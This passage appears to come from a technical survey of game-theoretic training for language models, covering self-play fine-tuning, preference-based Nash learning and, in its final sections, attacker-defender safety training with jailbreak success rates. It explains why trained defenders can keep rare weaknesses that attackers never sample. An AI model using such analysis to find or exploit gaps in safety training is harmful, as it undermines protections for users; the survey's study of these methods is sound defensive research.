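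The players update only a small table of probabilities for each question, and the language model's weights never change. Jacob and colleagues use a method that keeps each player's regret low, where regret is how much more reward the player would have received from the best fixed policy in hindsight. This guarantees that average play converges to the set of coarse correlated equilibria. In such an equilibrium, the players' choices may be correlated, and neither player can gain by committing in advance to one fixed policy. This condition is weaker than a Nash equilibrium, and the guarantee applies to average play, not to the final policies.

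A stronger theorem shows that, because the players share a payoff, the final policies of similar methods converge to a Nash equilibrium of the penalised game if the penalty's gradient doesn't change too fast. The KL penalty fails this condition near zero probability. A small modification would fix this, but Jacob and colleagues leave it out because the method converged well in practice.

On the harder of two sets of school science questions, the procedure raised the accuracy of LLaMA-7B from 47.3% to 58.3%, more than the 56.0% reported for the much larger LLaMA-65B. But on a test of helpful, honest and harmless answers, LLaMA-13B scored 61.1% with the procedure, below the 69.2% it scored with the discriminator's initial judgments alone. The equilibrium can therefore be worse than the starting point even where convergence is well supported.

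### A searcher and a generator that may abstain

Park, Cho and Lee (2026), in *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training*, derive a closed-form equilibrium for a model of their training method. A searcher collects documents, and a generator either answers from them or abstains. The searcher earns a reward of 1 if the documents are sufficient and the generator doesn't abstain. The generator earns 1 for a correct answer from sufficient documents or for abstaining when the documents are insufficient.

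These rewards have a useless equilibrium much like the one with blank messages. If the searcher never finds sufficient documents and the generator always abstains, the generator earns 1 every time. The searcher earns nothing, but it can't gain by searching better, because the generator would abstain anyway.

Park and colleagues analyse a milder form of this problem, in which the generator accepts easy evidence and rejects hard evidence that it could have used. In their model, evidence has a difficulty between 0 and 1, and the generator commits to a threshold θ above which it abstains. A helpful searcher then supplies the easiest sufficient evidence, and a sneaky searcher supplies sufficient evidence that is hard enough to be rejected. Let α be the weight on insufficient evidence, γ the weight on the sneaky searcher's evidence, and c the probability of a correct answer from the hardest evidence.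 Apart from a constant, the generator's payoff is

α(1 − θ), plus γc if θ = 1.

The sneaky searcher always chooses difficulty 1, so a threshold between 0 and 1 has a drawback for the generator and no benefit. At equilibrium, θ is therefore 0 if α > γc and 1 if α < γc. With α = 0.4 and c = 0.7, for example, the generator rejects all but the easiest evidence at γ = 0.5 but accepts everything, including all the insufficient evidence, at γ = 0.6. This abrupt change is an artefact of the simple model, but it shows why training needs enough hard examples that the generator can answer.

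In the actual training, Park and colleagues create hard examples by adding irrelevant documents to sufficient ones instead of using a sneaky searcher. Leaving these examples out lowered average accuracy on seven question-answering benchmarks by 2.6 points with Qwen3-8B, and the generator abstained more often when it should have answered. The full method scored 47.2%, compared with 45.6% for the best alternatives.

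The generator leads in the closed-form game, but neither role leads in the main experiments, because one shared model learns from the sum of both roles' losses. Park and colleagues state that their analysis gives no convergence guarantee for training. If a run diverges, they report its last stable checkpoint.

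## Self-play against earlier versions and over preferences

In self-play, both players are copies of one model. Language-model researchers use two kinds. In the first, a model learns to distinguish the answers in a dataset from those its previous version wrote. The dataset is a known target, but whether training reaches it is an open question. In the second, two copies answer the same prompt and compete for a judge's preference. The equilibrium may require the model to randomise, and ordinary updates circle it instead of converging to it.

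### Telling the dataset from the previous version

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, introduced the first kind as SPIN. One of their prompts asks how most commuters in Southampton travel. The dataset's answer admits to having no current data and names buses as the historical favourite. The starting model instead gives exact percentages (55% by car, 12% by bike) that it has probably made up. SPIN raises the probability of the first answer relative to the second. The updated model then answers the prompts afresh, and its new answers become the rejected ones in the next round. (Chen and colleagues call the dataset's answers human, but OpenAI's models produced the dialogues in it.)

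For any answer a, let r(a) = log(p_new(a)/p_old(a)), where p_old is the previous version and p_new is the one in training. Each round minimises the average of

log(1 + exp(−β[r(h) − r(g)])),

where h is the dataset's answer and g is the old version's. This is the DPO loss, with the old version as the reference model and its answers as the rejected ones.

Chen and colleagues derive the loss from a game. A discriminator scores answers to distinguish the dataset's answers from the old version's. A generator then maximises its average score minus β times its KL divergence from the old version. If the score has the form βr, the generator's best policy is p_new, so a single update trains both players. As with *CoVerRL*, the players share weights, which rules out a local Nash equilibrium in the usual sense. The question is therefore whether repeating the update leads to a fixed point, a version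 that the update leaves unchanged.

Suppose some setting of the network reproduces the dataset's distribution exactly. Chen and colleagues prove that a version with this distribution is a global minimum of its own loss, so training can stop there. For any other version, they prove that a different model has a lower loss whenever β is below a threshold that depends on the version. With a suitable β, training therefore stops only when the model matches the data. This identifies the fixed point but doesn't show that successive versions approach it.

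A further theorem makes this easy to check. If each round finds the exact minimum, then

p_new ∝ p_old × (p_data/p_old)^(1/β).

Apart from a constant, each round multiplies log(p_data/p_old) by 1 − 1/β, so successive versions approach the data only if β is above ½. Suppose the dataset favours one answer over another by 2 to 1 and the model starts out indifferent. At β = 5, the model's odds become 1.15 to 1 after one round, and the remaining gap in log-odds shrinks by a fifth each round. At β = 0.1, the odds become 1,024 to 1 after one round and about 10²⁴ to 1 in favour of the other answer after two. Chen and colleagues used β = 0.1 for three rounds and 5 for the fourth. Their runs presumably stayed stable because each round made only two passes over the data at a very low learning rate and so stopped far short of the exact minimum.

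Gradient training can also stop too early. At the start of a round, p_new equals p_old, so the average SPIN gradient is β/2 times that of ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The generated answers contribute nothing to it, because a model's log-probability gradient averages zero over its own samples. Any model at which the ordinary fine-tuning gradient is zero is therefore also a stationary point of SPIN, even if it doesn't match the data. If it doesn't match, the theorem shows only that it isn't a global minimum.

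In the experiments, SPIN improved on ordinary fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues started from a 7-billion-parameter model that others had already fine-tuned, and used 50,000 prompts from the same fine-tuning dataset. The average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.14 to 60.80 after one round of SPIN, then to 62.12, 62.97 and 63.16 over the next three. Another pass of ordinary fine-tuning lowered the starting model's score to 57.23. DPO on about 62,000 pairs judged by GPT-4 gave 61.31.

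Chen and colleagues take the shrinking gains as a sign that the model had reached a limiting point. The gains would probably have shrunk even if it hadn't, because the team also cut the peak learning rate to a fifth for the last two rounds and raised β fiftyfold for the last one.

### A weakening signal

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SPACE*, argue that SPIN becomes unstable as it succeeds in matching the dataset's answers. When the generated answer is identical to the dataset's, r(h) − r(g) is zero whatever the new model does, so every parameter setting gives the same loss.

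SPIN's loss is constant for a pair of identical answers, but not whenever the distributions match. Wang and colleagues write the objective as the difference between two losses, which becomes constant when the distributions match, whereas Chen and colleagues apply a single loss to a difference. If the dataset and the old version both choose between two answers with equal probability, half the pairs contain different answers, and the average loss over those pairs rises if the model moves away from even odds.

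The penalty can be tiny, though. Moving the model from 50% to 73% on one answer raises the average SPIN loss by about 0.0006 at β = 0.1, so noise could easily shift the model. At β = 1, the same move raises the loss by about 0.06.

SPACE, the remedy, scores the two answers separately. With one generated answer per dataset answer, its loss is that of an ordinary classifier,

−log σ(r(h)) − log σ(−r(g)),

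where σ is the logistic function. In the two-answer example, the move to 73% raises this loss by about 0.065. That is barely more than SPIN's figure at β = 1, so near the fixed point the choice of β matters more than the separation.

Separate scoring has a clearer benefit earlier in training. SPIN can widen the gap between r(h) and r(g) by lowering both, as long as r(g) falls faster. Wang and colleagues observed this in SPIN's first round, where the dataset's answers became less likely. Since probabilities sum to one, the probability removed from both sets must go to other answers, which the loss doesn't directly constrain. Under SPACE, the dataset's answers became more likely.

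Wang and colleagues prove that the global minimum of the SPACE loss is the data distribution and that a model which reaches it stays there, which they call provably stable convergence. The proof assumes that the network can represent the data distribution and that a round of training finds the global minimum. Under those assumptions, one round of SPACE is enough, but so is one round of SPIN at β = 1, or ordinary fine-tuning to its own global minimum. The theorem therefore can't explain why several rounds help.

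In experiments on Mistral-7B, SPIN's average score on ten benchmarks was 48.42 before training, peaked at 49.33 in the third round and ended at 48.57. SPACE improved every round and reached 52.43. Most of SPIN's decline after its peak came from GSM8K, a set of school math problems, where its score fell from 40.26 to 34.70. That score had already dropped to 32.85 in the second round and recovered, so the decline looks more like erratic movement than a steady collapse near the fixed point.

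### Self-play as imitation

In *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) place SPIN within adversarial imitation learning, an older framework from robotics. In this framework, a reward player looks for a reward that is higher for the expert's behaviour than for the learner's, and the learner then maximises it. SPIN fits this description if the dataset is the expert and the reward is βr.

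This view leads to a theorem that after K rounds, the duality gap is at most proportional to (D + B)R²/√K. The duality gap is the sum of what each player could gain by switching to a best response, so it measures how exploitable the pair is. R bounds the size of the reward, D bounds the KL divergence between the expert and any policy the learner could adopt, and B is a similar bound for rewards.

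The premises are strong:

- The learner can represent the expert exactly, and the reward player can represent the true reward.
- Rewards are bounded, and so are D and B. An unrestricted network can make any of the expert's answers arbitrarily unlikely, so for such a network D is infinite.
- The objective is linear in the difference between the two average rewards, unlike SPIN's logistic loss.
- Both players solve their step exactly in every round, without sampling error.

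The theorem is also limited to the average iterate, a policy that picks one of the K versions at random for each answer. Li and colleagues acknowledge that practitioners use the last version and that whether it converges remains an open question. Their main experiment has three rounds, and halving the bound from its value at that point would take twelve rounds in total.

The analysis suggests improving SPIN by keeping the rewards small. The resulting method, SPIF, uses a squared loss that pulls the scaled reward βr towards 1/c for the dataset's answers and towards −1/c for generated ones. The loss is smallest when an answer's scaled reward is (p_data − p_old)/(p_data + p_old), divided by c. If the dataset gives an answer 80% of the time and the old version gives it 20% of the time, that value is 0.6/c. It can never exceed 1/c, whereas SPIN's log ratio has no such limit.

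In SPIN's first round, Li and colleagues saw the gradient norm fall from about 10⁴ to about 10⁻⁴, while SPIF's stayed between roughly 10 and 100. SPIN's gradient probably shrank because the model had learned to separate its training pairs, rather than because it had converged. Once β[r(h) − r(g)] reaches 10, the slope of the logistic loss is only about 0.00005. Fresh answers in the next round would raise the gradient again.

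### Self-play as divergence minimisation

*IRIS* (Liao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same methods by the distance between model and data that each one reduces. It uses Rényi divergences, which have an adjustable order α. SPIN corresponds roughly to α near 1, where the Rényi divergence becomes the KL divergence, and SPIF to α = 2. SPACE fits less well, because the paper associates it with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which isn't a Rényi divergence.

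Their own loss is

−(1/(α − 1)) log E[exp((α − 1) r(h))] + (1/α) log E[exp(α r(g))],

where E is the average over answers. A larger α gives more weight to generated answers that the new model wrongly favours. IRIS starts with a large α and reduces it as the gap between real and generated answers closes.

Liao and colleagues prove that the data distribution minimises this loss for every α and is a fixed point of the rounds. Like Chen and colleagues, they don't prove that training reaches it. They credit the two separate terms with preventing the falling rewards seen in SPIN. The reward on the dataset's answers rose in their runs, but the loss doesn't guarantee this, because adding the same constant to every r leaves the loss unchanged, as in SPIN.

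The table gives each method's best average over the rounds in three comparisons. The benchmarks differ, so scores are comparable only within a column.

| Method | Wang and colleagues, Mistral-7B | Li and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | Liao and colleagues, Zephyr-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.42 | 63.24 | 38.35 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | – | 64.88 | 41.99 |
| SPIN | 49.33 | 64.78 | 41.17 |
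| SPACE | 52.43 | 65.70 | 42.40 |
| SPIF | – | 66.67 | 42.40 |
| IRIS | – | – | 44.57 |

Each new method performs best in the paper that introduces it. SPIN scores slightly below supervised fine-tuning in both comparisons that include the two, although Liao and colleagues write that every self-play method surpassed fine-tuning. Their fine-tuned model had four times as much data. SPIF's lead over SPACE on Qwen3-4B shrinks to 0.4 points on the larger Qwen3-14B and disappears on Zephyr-7B, where SPIF also declined after its third round.

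An adjustable α seems to help. In Liao and colleagues' tests, the best fixed value scored 43.14 and the adaptive schedule scored 44.57. But benchmark scores don't measure how far a model is from the data distribution, so they can't show whether any of these runs approached the fixed point.

### Two copies and a judge

The second kind of self-play uses a judge's preferences instead of a dataset to match. Given two answers to a prompt, the judge prefers the first with some probability, and each player's payoff is its win rate minus ½. The game is zero-sum and treats both players alike. At its Nash equilibrium, both players can use the same policy, which wins at least half the time on average against any other policy.

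The usual alternative is to fit a score to each answer and train the language model to maximise it. Under the standard Bradley–Terry model, the probability of preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores. This rules out cyclic preferences, but groups of people can have them. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) gives the classic example. One type of annotator ranks three answers A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. If the types are equally common, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each two times in three. No single answer is best, and the equilibrium gives each a probability of one third.

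Suppose a model starts with probabilities of 60%, 20% and 20% for answers A, B and C. A natural update multiplies each answer's probability by exp(η × its win rate against the current policy) and rescales the total to 1. C has the highest win rate at first (57%), so its probability grows. B then has the highest win rate, followed by A, then C again. With very small steps, the policy circles the equilibrium for ever, as in the circling game. With finite steps, it spirals outwards. At η = 1, each lap near the equilibrium takes about 65 updates and increases the policy's distance from it by about 35%.

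With small steps, the average of the policies over a full lap gives each of the three answers a probability of one third. The log of the ratio between A's and B's probabilities changes at a rate equal to the difference between their win rates. After a full lap the ratio is back where it started, so that difference averages zero over the lap. The same holds for the other pairs, so all three answers have equal win rates against the average policy, which happens only if that policy is uniform.

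Using the average policy would mean storing every version and picking one at random for each answer. Averaging the versions' weights isn't equivalent, because a network's output probabilities aren't linear in its weights. In practice engineers deploy the last version, which may be anywhere on the spiral.

Giving both players a KL penalty with a fixed reference model makes the last version converge. Pásztor and colleagues describe this approach, Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues proposed. At the equilibrium of the penalised game,

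p(a) ∝ p_ref(a) × exp(w(a)/β),

where w(a) is the win rate of answer a against p itself. If the reference gives the three answers equal probabilities, the equilibrium doesn't move. With the starting model as the reference and β = 0.1, it moves to 47.5%, 17.3% and 35.2%. An opponent that always answers C beats this policy 55% of the time, so the guarantee of winning at least half is gone.

A smaller β brings the penalised equilibrium closer to the original one but slows convergence. In *COMAL*, Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues (2026) prove that each multiplicative update, with the penalty included, reduces the KL divergence to the penalised equilibrium by a fraction of at least ηβ/2 if η is at most β/(β² + ½). At the largest permitted step, the guaranteed reduction per update is about 1% for β = 0.1 and about 0.01% for β = 0.01.

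### Making the last version converge

COMAL keeps β fixed and updates the reference policy instead. In each round, it solves the penalised game and makes the solution the new reference. In the example, the first round gives the policy above. The second gives a policy with probabilities 33.7%, 21.6% and 44.7%, which no opponent can beat more than 52% of the time. Near the equilibrium, each further round reduces the remaining distance to it by about 28%.

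This works because each round satisfies

p_new(a) ∝ p_old(a) × exp(w_new(a)/β),

where w_new is the win rate against the new policy. The plain update uses the win rate against the old one, so it responds to an opponent that has already moved. Optimisation researchers call the version with new win rates a proximal-point step. It gives an exact accounting of progress towards an equilibrium policy p*:

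KL(p*, p_new) = KL(p*, p_old) − KL(p_new, p_old) − (P − ½)/β,

where P is the rate at which p* beats p_new. The equilibrium policy never loses on average, so P is at least ½ and the divergence from equilibrium can't grow, whatever the value of β.

An extragradient step approximates this without an inner loop by measuring win rates a second time, against the trial policy. In the example with η = 1, it halves the distance to the equilibrium about every 150 updates, while the plain update doubles the distance about as often. Optimistic methods avoid the second measurement by reusing win rates from the previous update.

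| Method, in the three-answer game | Where it leads | Best opponent's win rate there |
|---|---|---|
| Plain multiplicative updates | Spirals outwards | Up to 67% |
| Average of the plain updates, small steps | One third each | 50% |
| KL penalty, fixed reference, β = 0.1 | 47.5%, 17.3%, 35.2% | 55% |
| COMAL | One third each | 50% |
| Extragradient, η = 1 | One third each | 50% |

In *COMAL*, Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues (2024 preprint) ran a less symmetric game of this kind, with an equilibrium of 4/11, 3/11 and 4/11. Iterative IPO and SPPO, two existing methods that approximate the multiplicative update, cycled away from it. Iterative DPO jumped between policies that nearly always gave one answer, because each round's comparisons showed that another answer beat the previous round's favourite. INPO, which uses a fixed reference, converged to the wrong point, and only COMAL reached the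 equilibrium.

Liu and colleagues' convergence theorem for COMAL assumes that some equilibrium gives positive probability to exactly the same answers as the initial model. A language model gives every string some probability, including gibberish, but an equilibrium can't, because an answer that loses to everything would lower its win rate. Taken literally, the assumption therefore fails for language models. This may be repairable, since the accounting identity only requires an initial model that can produce every answer the equilibrium uses. A further theorem in the 2026 version allows approximate solutions to each penalised game, provided that every round makes enough progress.

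A more serious limitation is that all these results are about tables of probabilities. The win rate is linear in each player's probabilities, which makes the game as simple as the circling game, but it isn't linear in a network's weights. The attracting cycles of Hsieh and colleagues, discussed earlier, show that extragradient can fail in games only slightly different from the circling game. The theorems carry over to networks only if each training step produces the exact distribution that the table update would.

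Liu and colleagues approximate this with a regression from INPO. The model samples pairs of answers, the judge picks a winner, and training moves the log-odds of winner against loser towards a target. The target is a weighted average of the reference's and the current model's log-odds, plus η/2. With unlimited data and a perfect fit, the result is exactly the penalised multiplicative update.

### COMAL on language models

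In the 2026 paper, Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B for 18 iterations on 64,000 instructions, resetting COMAL's reference policy every six iterations. The judge was an equal mixture of two reward models, and the preferences of such a mixture can't always be reduced to a single score. The same judge then compared the trained models on a separate set of instructions.

COMAL beat iterative IPO 60% of the time and INPO 64% of the time on Llama, and 57% and 58% on Qwen. The Qwen comparison is cleaner because every method used the same regularisation. On Llama, COMAL used weak regularisation for six iterations and strong regularisation afterwards, while each run of the other methods used one strength throughout. Those methods deteriorated quickly after six iterations with weak regularisation and improved less with strong regularisation. The Llama comparison therefore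 can't separate the effect of moving the reference from the effect of changing the regularisation strength.

In the preprint's earlier experiment, Liu and colleagues used a different judge and trained a smaller model, Qwen2-1.5B, for up to 42 iterations. COMAL's best version beat INPO's best version only 51.3% of the time. The test set, AlpacaEval, has 805 instructions, so the standard error is nearly 2 points and the result is compatible with a tie. However, COMAL kept improving after INPO had begun to decline.

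The training settings were also far outside the range covered by the convergence theorem. With the weak regularisation, the step size η was 500 and the KL coefficient was about 0.00067, for which the theorem allows a step size of at most about 0.0013. With the strong regularisation, η was still about 150 times too large. The theorem's limit may well be conservative, and a network trained at a low learning rate moves much less than the formula prescribes. But the stability of these runs isn't evidence that they were stable for the reason the theorem gives.

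The win rates also don't show that COMAL reached an equilibrium. An equilibrium policy must win at least half the time against every possible opponent, including one trained specifically to beat it, and the experiments included only other methods' models. Each model beats those ranked below it, so the published win rates contain no cycle. Cyclic preferences are the main reason to seek a Nash equilibrium instead of maximising a score, and these comparisons don't show that they mattered.

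On standard tests, COMAL kept most of the models' general abilities. GPT-4, which had no part in the training, rated COMAL's Llama model above iterative IPO's on AlpacaEval (53.5 against 50.6) but below it on Arena-Hard (41.3 against 43.8).

### Letting one player answer second

Pásztor and colleagues avoid the cycle by changing the order of play. In their game a leader writes an answer, and a follower reads it and tries to write one that the judge prefers. The leader maximises its win rate against the follower's reply. Each player can also have a KL penalty.

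Suppose the three types of annotator make up 40%, 35% and 25% of the population. The follower's best reply to A is C, and A then wins 40% of the time. B and C win 35% and 25% against their best replies, so the leader always answers A. At the Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game, the model answers A 50% of the time, B 20% and C 30%. Pásztor and colleagues consider this randomness undesirable where users need consistent answers. Without penalties, their game always has a solution in which neither player randomises.

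The follower's best reply to A depends only on A, not on how often the leader gives that answer. The game therefore reduces to two ordinary optimisation problems, as in the agent-and-monitor game discussed earlier, and nothing causes training to cycle when the policies are tables of probabilities. Pásztor and colleagues prove that the solution is unique if both penalties are positive and the leader's reference model gives every answer nonzero probability.

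The leader and follower are trained by two-timescale gradient learning. Since their payoffs sum to a constant, the leader loses nothing by ignoring its effect on the follower's reply. The separation is less complete with neural networks, because the follower practises only on answers the leader gives, and learning to improve one answer can change how the follower handles another.

In return, the leader gives up the Nash policy's guarantee of winning at least half the time against any opponent that can't see its answer first. The leader wins only 40% of the time against an opponent that always says C, the same as against one that sees its answer.

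The follower can also improve answers after training. Starting from A, it proposes C, then B, then A again. After three answers, every type of annotator has seen its favourite. Repeated samples from a fixed policy could take longer to cover all three.

In experiments with models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, Pásztor and colleagues found that the follower consistently beat models trained by ordinary reward maximisation and by Nash learning. It also improved answers from models it hadn't trained with. The follower had an advantage in the comparison because it worked from a draft and used the computation of two answers. The leader, which answers without a draft, performed about as well as the approximate Nash policy.

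## Training an attacker and a defender together

Safety training has the same order of play as the leader-and-follower game just described. An attacker writes a prompt, a defender reads it and responds, and a judge, usually another language model, scores the response. The attacker earns reward when the defender gives a harmful response, and often when the defender refuses a harmless request. The defender earns reward for avoiding both mistakes. Researchers hope the pair settles at an equilibrium where no prompt draws a harmful response.

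### A theorem about safety at equilibrium

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, state this hope as a theorem to motivate their method, Self-RedTeam. In their idealised game, the defender's reward is −1 for a harmful response and between 0 and 1 for a safe one, and the attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's. The theorem states that the defender responds safely to every prompt at a Nash equilibrium.

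The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that at equilibrium the defender responds harmfully to some prompt. The attacker could send that prompt every time, so the defender can't average more than −1. A defender that refused everything would average at least 0, so the defender would gain by switching, and the pair wasn't at an equilibrium.

The last step of the proof holds only if refusal scores at least 0 on every prompt. In the actual training, refusing a harmless request is penalized, and refusal would score below 0 if that penalty exceeded the reward for harmlessness. Liu and colleagues also suggest treating some requirements as rules, one of which forbids the defender from refusing harmless requests. A defender that refuses everything would break that rule, so the proof would need another fallback, such as a defender that refuses only harmful requests. That defender would have to be able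 to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

The judge also has to be accurate, because "safe" in the theorem means only that the judge gives a score of 0 or more. If the judge misses some kind of harm, the defender can keep producing it at equilibrium. If the judge wrongly scores every possible response to some prompt below 0, the attacker's best strategy is to keep sending that prompt, and the defender can't counter it.

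The guarantee requires that the attacker be free to switch to any prompt. In Self-RedTeam, the attacker instead rewrites seed prompts, half harmful and half harmless, and earns a bonus for preserving their intent. At best, the guarantee covers the prompts that the attacker can write under these conditions.

Finally, the game has to be zero-sum. Otherwise the prompt that hurts the defender most may not be the one that earns the attacker the most reward. An attacker that loses more by straying from its seed than it gains from a harmful response won't exploit the weakness. Self-RedTeam's bonuses for format and faithfulness break the zero-sum structure. Liu and colleagues argue that large enough bonuses act like fixed rules and keep the solution close to that of a zero-sum game. They acknowledge that the theorem describes an equilibrium and doesn't guarantee that training reaches one.

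### Prompts that the attacker never sends

The proof has a gap even if all four premises hold. It assumes the defender gives one fixed response to each prompt, but a language model samples its responses.

Suppose there are two prompts. On prompt A, the best the defender can do is refuse, which scores 0. On prompt B, a good answer scores 1 and a harmful one scores -1. The attacker always sends A, and the defender always refuses it. If it were sent B, the defender would give a good answer half the time and a harmful one half the time, for an average of 0. This is a Nash equilibrium, because the attacker can't gain by switching to B, where the average score would still be 0, and the defender can't gain by improving its response to B, which the attacker never sends. The equilibrium guarantees an average score of at least 0 on every prompt, but half of the defender's responses to B would still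 be harmful.

*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) closes this gap with a stricter notion of equilibrium. A subgame is the rest of a game after some moves have been made, so here every possible prompt starts one. An equilibrium is subgame perfect if play is optimal in every subgame, including those that never arise. The equilibrium in the example is not subgame perfect, because the defender's response to prompt B is not optimal.

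Their theorem assumes that every prompt has a fallback response scoring at least 0. Every response that the defender gives at a subgame-perfect equilibrium then scores at least 0, because an optimal defender gives positive probability only to the highest-scoring responses to a prompt, and these score at least as much as the fallback. With the reward weights in MAGIC, a response that the judge labels safe always scores at least 0.5 and one that it labels harmful scores at most −0.5, so the sign of the score matches the judge's verdict.

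The proof does not involve the attacker. It shows only that a defender that is optimal on every prompt is safe on every prompt, which would be true even without a game. As with the agent-and-monitor theorem discussed earlier, a language model with finite parameters can generally only approach such an equilibrium.

### Small changes and penalised attackers

Gradient training can at best find a local equilibrium. The safety proof for Nash equilibria doesn't apply to local equilibria because it relies on the attacker switching entirely to the worst prompt, which is a large change of policy.

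Suppose the defender's only weakness is one particular 50-token prompt, and the attacker gives each of its tokens a probability of 10%. The attacker then sends this prompt with probability 10⁻⁵⁰, so no training run will ever sample it. A small weight change that made the prompt ten times more likely would add almost nothing to the attacker's reward, and if the same change made the attacker slightly worse at anything else, its reward would fall. The pair can therefore be at a local equilibrium while the defender still has the weakness.

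A KL penalty gives the attacker a further reason not to switch. Self-RedTeam uses a coefficient of β = 0.01. If the reference model also gives the prompt a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰, the penalty for always sending it would be 0.01 × log(10⁵⁰), or about 1.15. An attacker that currently averages 0 would gain only 1 from the harmful response, which is less than the penalty, so it doesn't switch. Its best policy under the penalty raises the prompt's odds by a factor of e¹⁰⁰, to about one in 3.7 million.

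If the players could set each probability separately, an exactly optimal defender would still correct its response to the prompt, because the prompt arrives occasionally. But the correction is worth only about 0.0000003 per exchange. In a network, the same weights affect the responses to many prompts, so training would give up this correction for a very small improvement on other prompts.

### What alternating training establishes

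MAGIC trains separate attacker and defender models using GRPO without a KL penalty. The defender learns for 15 steps while the attacker stays frozen, then the attacker learns while the defender stays frozen. Wen and colleagues describe this alternation as an approximation to subgame perfection, with the defender's steps used in place of a best response to every prompt.

The defender trains only on prompts that the attacker writes, so training doesn't push it towards a best response on other prompts. Both models get the same number of steps at the same learning rate, so a two-timescale argument, which would need the defender to learn faster than the attacker, doesn't apply. If the updates stop, the training rule implies only that both models are at a stationary point.

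Wen and colleagues also played attackers and defenders from different stages of training against each other on 320 harmful requests. The attacker improved early on, but its progress then slowed, which Wen and colleagues interpret as the game reaching an equilibrium. But an attacker can also stall for lack of a training signal. The group size is four, so if 1% of attacks succeed, about 96% of groups contain no successful attack to learn from.

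Self-RedTeam shows that a defender can succeed in the game and still be unsafe against other attacks. During training, the share of attacks that the defender handled harmlessly settled near 100%. After training, Qwen2.5-7B still gave harmful responses to 48.9% of the prompts in WildJailbreak, a separate adversarial set.

### Separate models with swapped rewards

In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) drop the assumption that the game is zero-sum. Their method, AdvGame, trains the defender to comply with harmless requests and to deflect harmful ones by engaging with the user without providing what they asked for.

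The AdvGame paper argues that a zero-sum attacker has too easy a task. Suppose a judge rates responses to a harmful request from 0 to 10 for compliance and for deflection. A fully harmful response gets 10 for compliance and 0 for deflection, while gibberish gets 0 for both. The defender's reward is the deflection score, which is 0 in both cases, so a zero-sum attacker would get the same reward for either response. AdvGame instead rewards the attacker with the compliance score, so only the harmful response is rewarded. For harmless requests, the attacker gets the deflection score and the defender gets the compliance score.

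During training, the judge picks the better of two responses rather than scoring them, which Paulus and colleagues consider more reliable. The attacker writes two prompts for each seed, and the defender responds twice to each. The judge picks the better response to each prompt, and both models learn from such comparisons with the DPO loss. To train the attacker, the judge compares the two prompts using only the better response to each. The attacker therefore faces a stronger defender than the real one. If a prompt draws a harmful response 10% of the time, both responses are harmful only 1% of the time, so the attacker has little incentive to look for rare failures.

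Paulus and colleagues show that their game has exactly one Nash equilibrium when the players' policies are tables of probabilities. The defender's problem splits into one problem per prompt, each with a KL-penalised objective that is strongly concave in the table's entries and so has a single maximum. The attacker affects how often a prompt arrives but not the best response to it. Once the defender's policy is fixed, the attacker's problem splits by seed in the same way. The attacker's KL penalty also keeps the probability of every prompt that the reference model could write above zero, so the defender can't neglect any of them.

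The rewards must also be finite. DPO infers them from how often the judge prefers one response to another. If the judge prefers deflection nine times in ten, the reward gap is log 9, and at AdvGame's β = 0.1 the equilibrium odds shift by a factor of 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion. If the judge always prefers deflection, the gap is infinite and there is no equilibrium at finite log-odds.

The analysis lets the defender's response depend on the seed the attacker started from, but in training the defender receives only the prompt. Suppose the attacker can write both a harmful seed and a harmless one in either of two wordings, A and B. If the defender complies with A and deflects B, the attacker does best to write harmful requests as A and harmless ones as B. The defender should then comply with B and deflect A, after which the attacker should swap its wordings. The defender's best response to a prompt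 therefore depends on the attacker's current strategy, and without a penalty the two players keep cycling.

If each success is worth 1 point and the reference models have no preference, a KL penalty with weight β makes the attacker and defender spiral inwards near the equilibrium. Each lap multiplies their distance from it by exp(−4πβ), a reduction of 72% at β = 0.1. With β set to zero, as in MAGIC, the players in this example would keep circling.

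Sharing weights across prompts has a similar effect, even for a defender that knows the seed. Suppose a weight change makes the defender 10 points safer on one kind of prompt and 2 points less safe on all others. The change is worthwhile if the first kind makes up more than a sixth of the prompts, which depends on the attacker. The defender's objective also isn't concave in a network's weights, so the proof of uniqueness no longer applies, and there may be several local equilibria or none.

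### Measured robustness

All these methods reduce attack success on HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests that includes ready-made adversarial versions. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) adds a fourth method, AdvGRPO, which trains the attacker and defender as separate models, alternating GRPO between them. The table gives attack success for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Evaluation by | Untrained | Self-RedTeam | Evaluators' own later method |
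|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 27.8% | 16.1% | – |
| Paulus and colleagues | 31.6% | 16.8% | 4.7% (AdvGame) |
| Wen and colleagues | 36.3% | 23.7% | 5.5% (MAGIC) |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | 18.8% | 16.8%, copied from the AdvGame paper | 8.1% (AdvGRPO) |

The figures for the untrained model differ by a factor of almost two, so only comparisons within a row are very informative. Even those are unreliable in the last row, because its Self-RedTeam figure comes from an evaluation with a much higher starting point.

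A fixed list of prompts is a weak test of a claim about every prompt, so Paulus and colleagues also ran three automated attacks that adapt to the target model. They gave their own trained attacker ten tries per request.

| Defender (Qwen2.5-7B) | PAIR | TAP | GCG | AdvGame's attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 45.0% | 48.8% | 61.6% | 55.6% |
| Self-RedTeam | 37.2% | 40.3% | 23.4% | 40.9% |
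| AdvGame | 7.2% | 10.0% | 25.3% | 11.3% |

AdvGame does far better than Self-RedTeam except against GCG, which isn't restricted to natural language and so produces prompts outside those AdvGame trains against. In the last column, the attacker is the defender's own training partner. If every try had the same independent chance of success, its 11.3% success rate over ten tries would mean about 1.2% per try. That is low, but the rate would be zero against a defender at the theorems' safe equilibrium.

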